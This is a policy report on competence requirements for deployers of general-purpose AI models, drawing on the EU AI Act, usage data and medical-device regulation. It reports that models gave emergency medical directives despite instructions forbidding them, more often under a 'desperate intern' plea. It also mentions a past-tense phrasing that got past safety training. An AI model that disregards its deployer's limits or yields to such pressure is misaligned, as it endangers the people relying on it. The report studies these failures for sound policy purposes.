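# Deployer competence requirements for general-purpose AI models

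## What is a deployer competence requirement, and why is a general-purpose model a hard case?

A deployer competence requirement is a rule that people or organisations using something in their work must have certain knowledge or skill, or at least work towards it. Forklift drivers, pilots and doctors work under such rules. The EU AI Act applies a mild version to every organisation whose staff use AI.

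A pilot qualified on the Airbus A320 may not, on that basis alone, command a Boeing 777 full of passengers. US federal rules (eCFR, *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*) require anyone in command of a jet to hold a type rating "for that aircraft". The requirement applies to a known cockpit with known limits and one job, flying a load from one runway to another. By contrast, an office worker whose employer has just provided a chatbot might, in a single week, ask it to draft a supplier contract, interpret a scan attached to an insurance claim, and write and run code that changes customer records. Elsewhere, those jobs belong to a lawyer, a radiologist and a programmer, who trained separately. The worker uses the same chatbot for all three, and nobody who built or bought it specified those jobs beforehand.

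### The parties and the purpose

The *developer* is the company that trains a model. The *deployer* is the organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone asking a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer. The *user* is the individual who operates the system. In a hospital, the deployer is the hospital and the user may be a nurse; a solicitor who works alone is both. The *provider*, in the Act's terms, is whoever places a model or system on the market under their own name, who may not be the developer. For example, a software company that builds a contract-checking tool on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that tool.

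A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks, whatever product a company builds it into. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the usual example. They can do so many tasks because of how developers train them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast them with task-specific AI, where the builder starts from a task such as credit scoring and collects examples labelled with the right answers. A language model instead learns to fill in missing words in text, and in doing so forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on.

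*Intended purpose* means the use that the provider intends for a system, as stated in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the concept is common to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product law. According to Aspen Digital, the Commission organised its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around intended purpose, and when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, lawmakers had to fit in a technology with many shifting purposes. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and "instructions for use" as the information that tells a deployer about that purpose and about proper use. Read literally, these definitions provide no way to judge whether a system works well, or whether someone is using it properly, until somebody has stated its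 purpose.

European law has ways of assigning a purpose to a general-purpose system. In May 2026 the European Commission addressed this in its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). High-risk systems are those that the Act subjects to strict duties because of their use, for example in recruitment. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem its intended purpose to include them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a rival reading, on which the customer defines the purpose by determining the specific use, and may take on a provider's obligations as a result. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome the draft as clarifying how far authorities may look past a provider's own description to what people actually do with a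 system, a question they describe as unsettled. Either reading settles who owes which legal duties, but neither is much help to someone planning a training course, because "anything the provider has not excluded" does not specify what to teach.

### Five forms of competence requirement

Competence rules come in five forms, which differ in what the rule-maker must know before writing them.

A *device-specific rule* ties competence to one model of machine. The type rating fits this definition exactly, while the forklift rule fits it more loosely because it goes by type of truck. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, says in its guide *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) » Training Assistance* that US employers must train drivers on the truck's controls, capacity, stability and operating limits. Such a rule depends on the machine having stable controls and limits that someone can write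 down, and on the surroundings staying similar. In a letter to a trucking association, OSHA (1999) explained that a driver who switches to the same type of truck from another manufacturer generally needs no new training, but a driver who moves to a site where the loads differ significantly in composition or stability does. OSHA also warned that general training in warehouse work does not prepare a driver for all warehouse situations.

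A *task-specific rule* applies to an activity, regardless of the equipment used. Hospitals grant doctors privileges to perform specific treatments, as the recruitment site PracticeLink's *You’ve got the degree and the training. How about the license?* describes. US flight rules require separate training before a pilot flies with night-vision goggles, whatever the aircraft. The rule-maker can know less about the equipment but must be able to define where the task begins and ends, and what counts as doing it well.

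A *professional licence* lets a person practise a whole occupation and choose the tools and methods. PracticeLink contrasts hospital privileges with the state medical licence, which covers "the general, undifferentiated practice of medicine". That licence certifies minimum competency and is not tied to any specialty, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Licensing of physicians*. Nobody lists the patients or instruments in advance, but the licensing board must assume that the occupation has recognisable boundaries and a shared body of knowledge, and that experienced members can tell good work from bad.

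A *general literacy duty* requires an employer to teach its staff general lessons about AI, such as that chatbots sometimes make things up. Under the AI Act's version, employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Of the five forms, this one assumes the least about how a system will be used. It does assume that some lessons apply across uses, and a warning about hallucination, the fluent statement of falsehoods, is a plausible example. *AI literacy* (2025), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, relays the Commission's view that employees who only use generative AI still need training on such risks. Even so, one of the first questions in the Bundesnetzagentur's advice on identifying training needs is what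 purpose people use the system for, so employers still have to list the uses themselves.

*Organisational authorisation* gives the permission to a company or institution, which must then train and supervise its own people. The Florida Board of Medicine's *General Requirements* describes a near example, the "house physician", who may practise only while working for a licensed hospital under a doctor's direct supervision. The match is not exact because the house physician also holds a limited personal licence. The job includes writing histories, examining patients, doing laboratory work and anything else the medical staff feel the person is capable of doing, so the state trusts the hospital to decide the remaining duties. That trust makes sense only if the hospital understands its own work, can see what its people are doing and can stop them.

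Actual regimes combine these forms. The forklift rule applies to a type of machine, but the employer trains, tests and certifies the driver.

### What the rules are for

OSHA wrote the forklift rule to reduce the injuries and deaths that occur when well-meaning operators are inadequately trained. The agency warns in its guide to the rule that training "will not be enough to eliminate accidents" and puts it alongside supervision, maintenance and building design.

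The person who gets hurt is often not the operator, and many competence rules are stricter when outsiders are at risk. Under US flight rules, a learner with the right training and an instructor's endorsement may fly solo, but needs the full ratings to carry another person or fly for hire. For the office worker with the chatbot, the outsiders are the supplier who signs the contract, the claimant whose scan was involved and the customers whose records changed. They did not choose the tool and may not know that anyone used it.

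Competence rules also give a court or an inspector someone to hold responsible. A forklift certificate must include the driver's name, the dates of training and evaluation, and the name of the trainer or evaluator. After a collision, an inspector can then ask whether the driver ignored the training or never had any. The Bundesnetzagentur applies similar reasoning to AI. It says a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results, so it recommends that employers keep records. This purpose deserves some suspicion, because an attendance sheet can be used to shift blame even when the course changed nobody's behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have at times pushed risk management onto end-users, which can undermine safety when those users lack practical control.

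### Accidents and misuse

Training helps people who are trying to do the job properly. It can therefore reduce accidents, where a well-meaning user causes harm or fails to prevent it, but it does little to stop deliberate misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues treat these as separate problems, under the headings of unreliable performance and malicious misuse.

Their main example of unreliable performance is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock reasonably well, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Nobody who set up the system meant it to lose money, and a supervisor who knew its weaknesses might have limited the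 damage. But teaching someone who wants a fraudulent contract to use the model well would probably make the fraud more convincing. Licensing bodies can refuse or strike off people they have reason to distrust, which may deter some misuse, but this check concerns character and access and would work just as well without an exam.

The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can mislead, because it requires no bad intent. It covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If the chatbot's provider had ruled out medical uses, the office worker who showed it a scan would be misusing it in the Act's sense. If a wrong answer then harmed the claimant, that would be an accident in the ordinary sense, of the sort that competence rules exist to prevent.

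### Competence at what?

A competence requirement allows a person to use something only if they can do certain things well enough. An aircraft largely determines what its pilot must be able to do, but a general-purpose model determines very little of what its users must be able to do, and no single party can specify the rest. Developers know the model best, but as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, they cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has connected it to particular tools in a particular setting. Deployers know the setting but have less insight into the model, and their staff will think up new uses for it themselves. It is therefore hard to say what an office worker who uses the model should be competent at.

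One answer is that the requirement has no content without a list of uses. Wang and colleagues provide the best support for this, though they write about testing models, not people. They argue that evaluators can test a task-specific system properly because its task gives them a target, defines the range of inputs and lets others repeat the result. A general-purpose model has no such target, so evaluators test broad capabilities that are often only loosely connected to real work. Rules aimed at the model itself then cover a lot but have little substance. Anyone examining users would have the same difficulty, because exam questions have to be based on tasks. The uses also differ in how they go wrong. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, call this heterogeneity a core regulatory challenge of AI, and one that general-purpose models make worse. It is also unclear what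 would count as a single use. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks more or less general depending on how finely one describes its use, and that "next-token prediction", which is what a language model does, sounds like a single narrow job. The think tank interface reports no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what the Act requires. This is consistent with the requirement having no content, though it could equally mean that few people have looked yet.

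The opposite answer is that professions have always licensed people for situations nobody listed. A medical board, for example, licenses new doctors without knowing which patients they will see. Schoen (1983), a study of how professionals think, quotes the standard explanation that a profession applies general principles to specific problems, so mastery of the principles can replace a list. Schoen goes further, arguing that a skilled practitioner facing an unfamiliar case "constructs a new theory of the unique case" and works out the ends along with the means (passages collected in Matuschak's online notes). If that is right, competence never depended on a purpose fixed in advance, and requiring a list holds AI users to a stricter standard than doctors.

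But the architect in those passages learns from variations on projects, and a doctor's unforeseen cases are all still cases of illness. A contract, a scan and a piece of code have only the model in common, and none of them is a variation on anything the office worker has practised. The second answer therefore holds only if a person can learn something about general-purpose models from one kind of task, such as contracts, and still rely on it when the next request is a scan.

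## Can anyone list what a general-purpose model will be used for?

The uses of a general-purpose model do not stay unknown after people have worked with it for years. The companies that run the models can look at what people asked for, and they have published a good deal of what they found. If the uses did stay unknown, nobody could build a training course around real work or check whether it covered the right things. People who say "nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model" may also mean one of two weaker claims: that a developer cannot write a complete list before release, or that an employer cannot say what its own staff will do with the model.

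### What people turn out to do

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). No research team could read a useful fraction of what so many people type, so AI companies use AI models to sort the conversations into categories.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) categorised what people used the consumer version of ChatGPT for. The team, mostly from OpenAI, published the study through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. An AI model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgements on a separate set of chats. Search Engine Journal puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025,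 while OpenAI's summary gives 1.5 million. Either sample is large enough that sampling error hardly matters, and mislabelling is a bigger concern. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming made up only about 4%. Writing was the most common use in work-related messages, at around 40%.

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, sorted conversations into more than 30 kinds of output (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the seven-day samples of earlier editions with continuous daily sampling. The main figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent for office work (an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, a web browser or other software). About 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and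 11% guidance. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

These categories are too broad to base training on. "Writing" covers both supplier contracts and wedding speeches, and a "document or report" could be a newsletter or the safety assessment for a bridge. Anthropic acknowledges that the type of output does not show what it is for. The shares also don't measure how much harm a mistake would do, which is what someone writing a competence rule would most want to know. Small shares can also represent heavy use. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so a use that accounted for one message in a thousand would be hidden inside a larger category but still amount to 18 million messages a week.

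The mix of uses also changes quickly. Search Engine Journal reports that over about a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work messaging on consumer accounts through December 2025. Work messages still more than tripled in the year to mid-2025, but personal messages grew faster, so the shift doesn't show that people are giving up on AI at work.

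Some work has also moved to agents, which the consumer figures leave out. One such agent is Codex, which OpenAI offers for coding and other work. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among people at outside organisations who actively used ChatGPT or Codex, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. Anthropic changed its methods for the June edition partly because chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use Claude.

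A study of a single occupation can get closer to what a trainer needs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's study of 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results than data analysis. A syllabus based on that ranking would therefore have emphasized activities other than the one scientists use the model for most.

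Few people can do this kind of research, because a handful of labs hold most data on real use, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Outsiders can rely on the labs' analyses, which often answer the labs' own questions, or on public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic staff still collected the data. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, may see nothing of how their models are used. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse of such models is harder to trace. Any record of their use would have to come from the deployer.

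### Why a developer cannot write the list first

Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer could list its broad uses as "writing, advice, coding" and be nearly right. It is harder to list uses in enough detail to distinguish the skills users need. For example, drafting a contract requires different skills from drafting a patient's discharge letter.

Listing a model's uses is hard partly because its developer has to find out what it can do by trying it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. The variety of possible uses also makes it very difficult to design tests that cover every way the model might fail. In one case they cite, researchers thought to put a harmful request in the past tense, and this got round the model's safety training. Useful abilities also have to be discovered by trying things,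 and millions of users will look for them in places the developer's testers did not.

Developers also add abilities to products already in use. OpenAI released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media then rose to 7.8% of the worldwide total, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A complete list of uses drawn up in March would have been out of date by the summer.

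Other companies then build on the model by writing their own standing instructions for it and connecting it to their own databases and software. If an insurer builds a claims assistant this way, the model's developer may not know that the assistant exists, let alone which records it can open. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside developers could launch their products directly inside ChatGPT, which increases the number of people who can give one model new uses.

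Even a precise request to an agent leaves open much of what the agent will do, so a developer who knew every request in advance would still not know every step. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell, it might search the web, write a program or open customer files, none of which the manager mentioned. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for minutes or hours, using tools and revising their approach as they go.

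Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Code to software developers as a tool for writing code, a much narrower purpose than that of the underlying model. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny later listed other uses, which he called "diverse and surprising". People had researched holidays, built slide decks, cancelled subscriptions, recovered wedding photos from a hard drive, monitored the growth of plants and controlled an oven. Anthropic responded in early 2026 by launching Cowork, which offers much the same agent without the command line. Software development makes up only a small share of what people do with Cowork, according to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork*. Anthropic could not have listed these uses beforehand, but it noticed them soon enough to design a product around them.

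### Why an employer struggles too

An employer can list the uses of a model more easily than a developer can, because it has perhaps a few hundred people to consider and a fair idea of what they do. But some of their AI use happens where the employer cannot see it. The ChatGPT studies cover accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains, and leave out accounts that organisations run. Search Engine Journal puts total ChatGPT traffic at roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. If a little over a quarter concerned work, as the study's shares imply, people were sending nearly 700 million work messages a day through accounts that their employers did not manage.

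That figure is better evidence of how much work an employer cannot observe by default, whatever its policy, than of how much use is forbidden. Some of the senders work for themselves, and some have a manager who knows and approves. Some of the work is sensitive. In early 2026, health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer plans, according to OpenAI (2026). A clinic that has never bought a chatbot cannot safely conclude that none of its staff use one for paperwork.

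Job titles are an unreliable guide as well, because the tools let people do work that other staff used to do. At OpenAI, engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex. OpenAI's employees have unusually easy access to agents and are strongly encouraged to use them, so other firms may see less of this. Still, the tendency seems to go beyond AI companies. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) cites a Microsoft survey of more than 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, in ten markets. Of these, 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. Microsoft sells AI tools, and respondents may overstate what they can do, but even a much lower figure would be a problem for an employer who plans training by job description, since the staff who most need their code checked may be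 in the finance department.

An employer could ask its staff what they use the model for. That would probably help, though anyone using a personal account against the rules has a reason to keep quiet. The employer could instead give everyone a company account and record their tasks, which would show most uses after the fact. Neither method produces a complete list before the staff start using the model.

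### Three kinds of deployment

How much of this matters to an organisation depends on what it has installed. A builder can list the uses of a *product with one function*, such as a tool that takes a contract and returns a list of risky clauses, even though it runs on a general-purpose model. The model may be able to write poetry or interpret a scan, but the lawyer using the tool can't ask for either. The builder can also measure how often the tool misses a clause and show users the sort of clause it tends to miss, and an examiner could set a fair test.

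Interface's proposed framework for workplace training makes a similar distinction. People who operate or oversee a recruitment-screening or credit-scoring system would need deep knowledge of that system, including how to recognise a malfunction, detect bias and decide when to override it. People who use a chatbot at work would learn about its limits and typical failures, how to check its outputs and when to refer a problem to someone else. Training for the recruitment system can be more specific because the decision its users face is known in advance.

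Listing a product's uses by its single function assumes that the design enforces that function. Claude Code was advertised for one purpose but accepted almost any request, and users soon gave it other kinds of tasks. The same might happen with a contract tool that has an open text box. A buyer who wants to know whether a list of uses will stay accurate should check what the product accepts as well as how its maker describes it.

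A *general assistant for staff*, such as a company-wide chatbot, largely fits the premise, but its broad patterns of use are fairly predictable. Chatterji and colleagues matched messages to a standard US catalogue of work activities and found that "making decisions and solving problems" ranked in the top two for every occupational group with enough data, including sales and education. In Anthropic's figures, documents and reports are the most common product of work conversations, at 20%. Some peaks follow the calendar. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and an accountancy firm could have prepared for that. An employer can thus teach staff to check a drafted report or a piece of advice before it has any record of their use, but it cannot foresee specific uses, such as someone in claims attaching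 a scan.

Records of use would later show that the model had been used to read the scan, and the next course could cover that use, but the misreading would already have harmed the claimant. A pilot earns a type rating before carrying passengers in a jet, whereas a syllabus based on observed use always reaches people after some of them have begun. The delay may be tolerable for frequent, minor errors, since each round of training can correct the last, but it is much less tolerable for a rare use that can badly hurt someone the first time.

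The premise holds most strongly for an agent with access to tools. A chatbot user normally reads one answer before asking for the next thing, and so knows what the model has done. Agents remove much of that step-by-step contact. When Anthropic compared how people produce blog posts and articles on its products, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The tasks people hand over are also getting longer. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026 about 70% of individual Codex users in its sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter had made one that would take more than eight hours. An AI model produced those estimates, and OpenAI advises treating them as directional. Even so, an employee who delegates a day's work cannot list every file the agent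 will open or every program it will run.

A list of the requests made to agents therefore no longer shows everything the agents are used for. Software can still record each step they take, but somebody has to read the record. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they may know about much of the work done for them only through what those tools pick out.

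## How do medical rules match users to devices and tests?

A company that sells a medical device in the US must normally supply "adequate directions for use". *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines these as directions that let a layperson use the device safely and for its intended purposes. They must cover every intended purpose, including any that the company advertises and any for which people commonly use the device. A leaflet can meet this requirement for a thermometer, but no leaflet would make a surgical laser safe in untrained hands.

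### A licence in place of instructions

For devices like the laser, the law instead requires a licensed practitioner. *Prescription devices* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers any device that is unsafe unless a legally licensed practitioner oversees its use, so adequate directions "cannot be prepared". The maker need not write directions for the public. In return, it may sell the device only to such practitioners or on their order, for use in their professional practice, and must usually mark it "Rx only".

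This rule is the strongest precedent for accepting competence in place of a list of uses, because it treats a person's training as a substitute for a text that nobody can write. It doesn't require the practitioner to train on the device or pass a test on it. A doctor may have been licensed thirty years before the laser existed, but the law still relies on the doctor to learn what it does and decide when to use it.

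The rule replaces only the directions for laypeople, however. The maker must still give practitioners the device's indications (the conditions it is for), methods of use, hazards and contraindications, for every purpose it intends or advertises. The one exception is that the maker may leave information out of the package if practitioners commonly know it already. A scalpel maker, for example, doesn't have to explain incisions to surgeons. In that case, surgeons' shared knowledge replaces even the list of purposes, but they built up that knowledge over generations, with a tool that cuts the same way every time.

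The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for specific uses, which limit what its maker may promote. Federal law still lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their own patients for other conditions, a practice known as off-label use. A doctor can therefore use a device for a purpose that no maker has stated and no regulator has reviewed, much as an office worker does when giving a chatbot a new kind of job.

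The doctor has some advantages over the office worker. The doctor understands the illness, can often look up how earlier patients fared, and may have to answer to a licensing board or a court for a careless choice. Every off-label use is still a treatment, so it falls within the doctor's training. But a medical licence doesn't help a doctor who asks a chatbot to draft a partnership agreement. The prescription rule is therefore a good model for a law that lets only clinicians rely on chatbots for clinical decisions, but not for a law about who may use a chatbot at all.

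### Reading mammograms

US law requires more than a state medical licence for some medical work. Under the eCFR's *Quality standards* for mammography (X-ray imaging of the breast), doctors who interpret images independently must also hold a specialist certificate or have three months' formal training, and must complete 60 hours of education in mammography. Most candidates must also have read at least 240 examinations under supervision in the previous six months. To stay qualified, doctors must read at least 960 examinations every two years and continue their education. Those who fall behind on readings must return to supervised work until they catch up.

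Under the mammography rules, a qualified doctor needs only 8 hours of training to move to a new imaging technology. The regulators evidently thought that most of the skill carries over, which is plausible, since the doctor is still looking for the same disease in the same organ. A user of a general-purpose model instead keeps the same tool and changes tasks. If the proportions were similar to those in mammography, a course on how chatbots work would correspond to the 8 hours, and the user would need something like the initial 60 hours and 240 supervised readings again for each new kind of task.

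Mammography regulators banned the use of general-purpose X-ray machines, even those fitted with special attachments for mammography. Clinics must use machines designed specifically for mammography, with FDA authorisation for that use where the law requires it. The ban meant that regulators did not have to work out what extra skill a doctor would need to read images from a general-purpose machine. A hospital could take the same approach to AI by letting staff interpret scans only with products built for that purpose, but it would then have to stop them from showing scans to chatbots on their phones.

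### Scoring a test, and then a chatbot

In the US, the FDA rates how much competence a laboratory test requires under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). According to its *CLIA Categorizations* page, the agency reads the instructions in the test's package insert and scores the test 1, 2 or 3 on each of seven criteria. Tests that total 12 or less are moderate complexity, and those that total more are high complexity.

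A test's category determines the qualifications staff need to run it. Broadly, someone with a high-school diploma and suitable training can run moderate-complexity tests, while high-complexity tests require a qualification in laboratory science or something similar. The simplest tests, such as those the FDA has cleared for home use, are "waived", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) exempts them from the personnel rules.

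With a flu test in a sealed cartridge, for example, a nurse inserts a swab, the machine carries out every step, and the screen shows positive or negative. The ingredients come pre-measured, and a fault produces a clear error message. This test would score 1 on every criterion, for a total of 7, and its maker could then apply for a waiver.

The FDA doesn't score chatbots, so its criteria need some reinterpretation to apply to one. "Reagents and materials" can mean the documents and instructions that an office worker gives the chatbot, and "quality control materials" can mean examples with known answers that the worker could use to check it. The table gives illustrative scores for the flu test and for two jobs the worker might give the same chatbot.

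| Criterion | Cartridge flu test | Chatbot shortens an email | Chatbot interprets a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Training and experience | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Preparing materials | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Operational steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration and quality control | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Troubleshooting and maintenance | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Interpretation and judgement | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **18** |
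| **Category** | Moderate | Moderate | High |

The worker can compare the shortened email with the original and needs no special knowledge to spot a mistake. Judging whether the chatbot has read the scan correctly takes a specialist's knowledge and experience. The worker also has to supply the right images and some medical history, and probably has no scans with known answers to test the chatbot on. A wrong reading triggers no error message. Only the operational steps get the same score, because the software does the work in both cases, so the ease of operation that users notice first is a poor guide to what they need to know.

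People could dispute individual scores, but the scan would still count as high complexity if its score were five points lower. The chatbot has no single score that could replace the scores for its two jobs. Their average is 12.5, which would mean that only specialists could use the chatbot to shorten emails, and a different pair of jobs would give a different average.

By default, CLIA treats unscored tests as high complexity. According to the CDC's *Test Complexities*, the same applies when a laboratory develops its own test or departs from the maker's approved instructions. This default is practical in a laboratory because each test has a name and someone can ask for a score. If an employer applied it to a chatbot, every use would need a specialist until somebody had identified and scored that use. The FDA's scorers also work from a package insert, and a general chatbot has no insert for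 reading scans.

CLIA sometimes uses a professional licence to make up for a missing safeguard, as the prescription rule does. A laboratory can run certain microscope examinations under a special, narrower category only if a doctor, dentist or other qualifying practitioner personally performs them during the patient's visit. One condition for that category is that no control materials exist to monitor the whole process, and the practitioner's judgement helps to compensate for their absence. The category covers only a short list of procedures, such as pinworm examinations and nasal smears.

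### Who may operate the robot?

US hospitals decide which of their surgeons are competent to perform robotic surgery, a process known as credentialing. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci System lets a surgeon work remotely through small incisions, and the FDA cleared it for removing the prostate in 2001. A medical licence and years of ordinary surgery prepare a surgeon poorly for using it. Experts at a trial in Washington State testified that even a surgeon skilled in open operations would need training on the robot, and that "confidence" comes only after 150 to 250 procedures.

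Hospitals in the state let surgeons operate alone well before they were proficient. Intuitive required two operations supervised by a proctor, an experienced surgeon. Each hospital set its own threshold for credentials. Harrison Medical Center required those two operations, Tacoma General required three, and Swedish Medical Center required four.

The trial concerned Fred Taylor, whose surgeon at Harrison had performed between 80 and 100 open prostate operations. Taylor's operation in 2008 was the surgeon's first on the robot without a proctor. Intuitive advised new users to choose simple cases, with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three such surgeries, and the surgeon didn't use the steep tilt because of his weight. Taylor suffered a torn rectal wall, needed a ventilator and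 could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

The surgeon and the hospital settled, and a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. In February 2017 the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict, six to three, and ordered a new trial, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The court ruled that the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

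Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product can fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Owens (2017) wrote for the majority that a doctor is not an intermediary between the maker and the hospital in the same way. The hospital bought the robot and cleared surgeons to use it, so it needed to know the risks to decide how much training to require. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do. The ruling interprets Washington's product liability statute. The court did not decide whether a maker must train users, because Taylor's widow did not pursue that claim on appeal.

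*Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017), a defence lawyer's commentary, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The state's hospital association had also sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. But the surgeon already had the warnings and still went ahead, so giving the user more information probably would not have helped. A hospital with the same information could have required more supervised operations or kept beginners from operating on difficult cases, though nobody can know whether Harrison would have done so.

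*Taylor* therefore supports letting the organisation decide who is competent and giving it the information it needs to do so. Intuitive knew that surgeons would use the robot to remove prostates, so it could say which patients were risky. The developer of a general-purpose model can warn a hospital that the model sometimes invents facts, but it can't give a limit like "a body mass index below 30" for uses it doesn't know about.

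### Chatbots that give medical advice

Prescription status applies only to medical devices, and US law defines a device as a product *intended* for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports that most large language models carry a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, so the FDA does not regulate them. The prescription rule restricts a device to professionals when it is too complicated to explain to the public. A chatbot that disclaims medical use can reach the public without directions for that use or a professional's involvement.

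Weissman and colleagues tested whether two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, would avoid acting as medical devices when told to. Under 2022 FDA guidance, decision-support software counted as a device if it gave a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if clinicians used it in an emergency, where they have no time to review its reasoning. The researchers instructed the models not to give advice of this kind, then presented five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose), repeating each one five times.

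All of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. When the researchers followed up with a plea from a "desperate intern", 36% to 80% of responses were device-like, depending on the model and the instructions. On questions about preventive care, both models' final answers were not device-like.

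Some of the emergency advice, such as inserting an intravenous catheter or giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only a trained clinician. Weissman and colleagues describe all of the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but their table shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for stroke, anaphylaxis and opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and a bystander cannot tell which kind of stroke it is. The percentages are a weak guide to what current systems do, because the models date from 2024 and each gave 25 emergency responses under each set of instructions. But the experiment shows that a disclaimer, or even a detailed instruction, can fail to keep a model's output within the purpose that its regulatory status depends on.

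The FDA has not yet settled how to treat such systems. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A month earlier the agency had published a discussion paper that proposed judging risk by how far the software goes beyond giving information towards acting by itself, and by how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The discussion paper does make clear that a device manufacturer must evaluate its finished product, whatever general-purpose model it uses. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a chatbot's model would therefore have to state a purpose and show that the tool is safe for it, while the chatbot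 could remain outside the rules.

The paper also raises the idea of assessing the AI itself somewhat like doctors, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. None of this is policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes the paper as only a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

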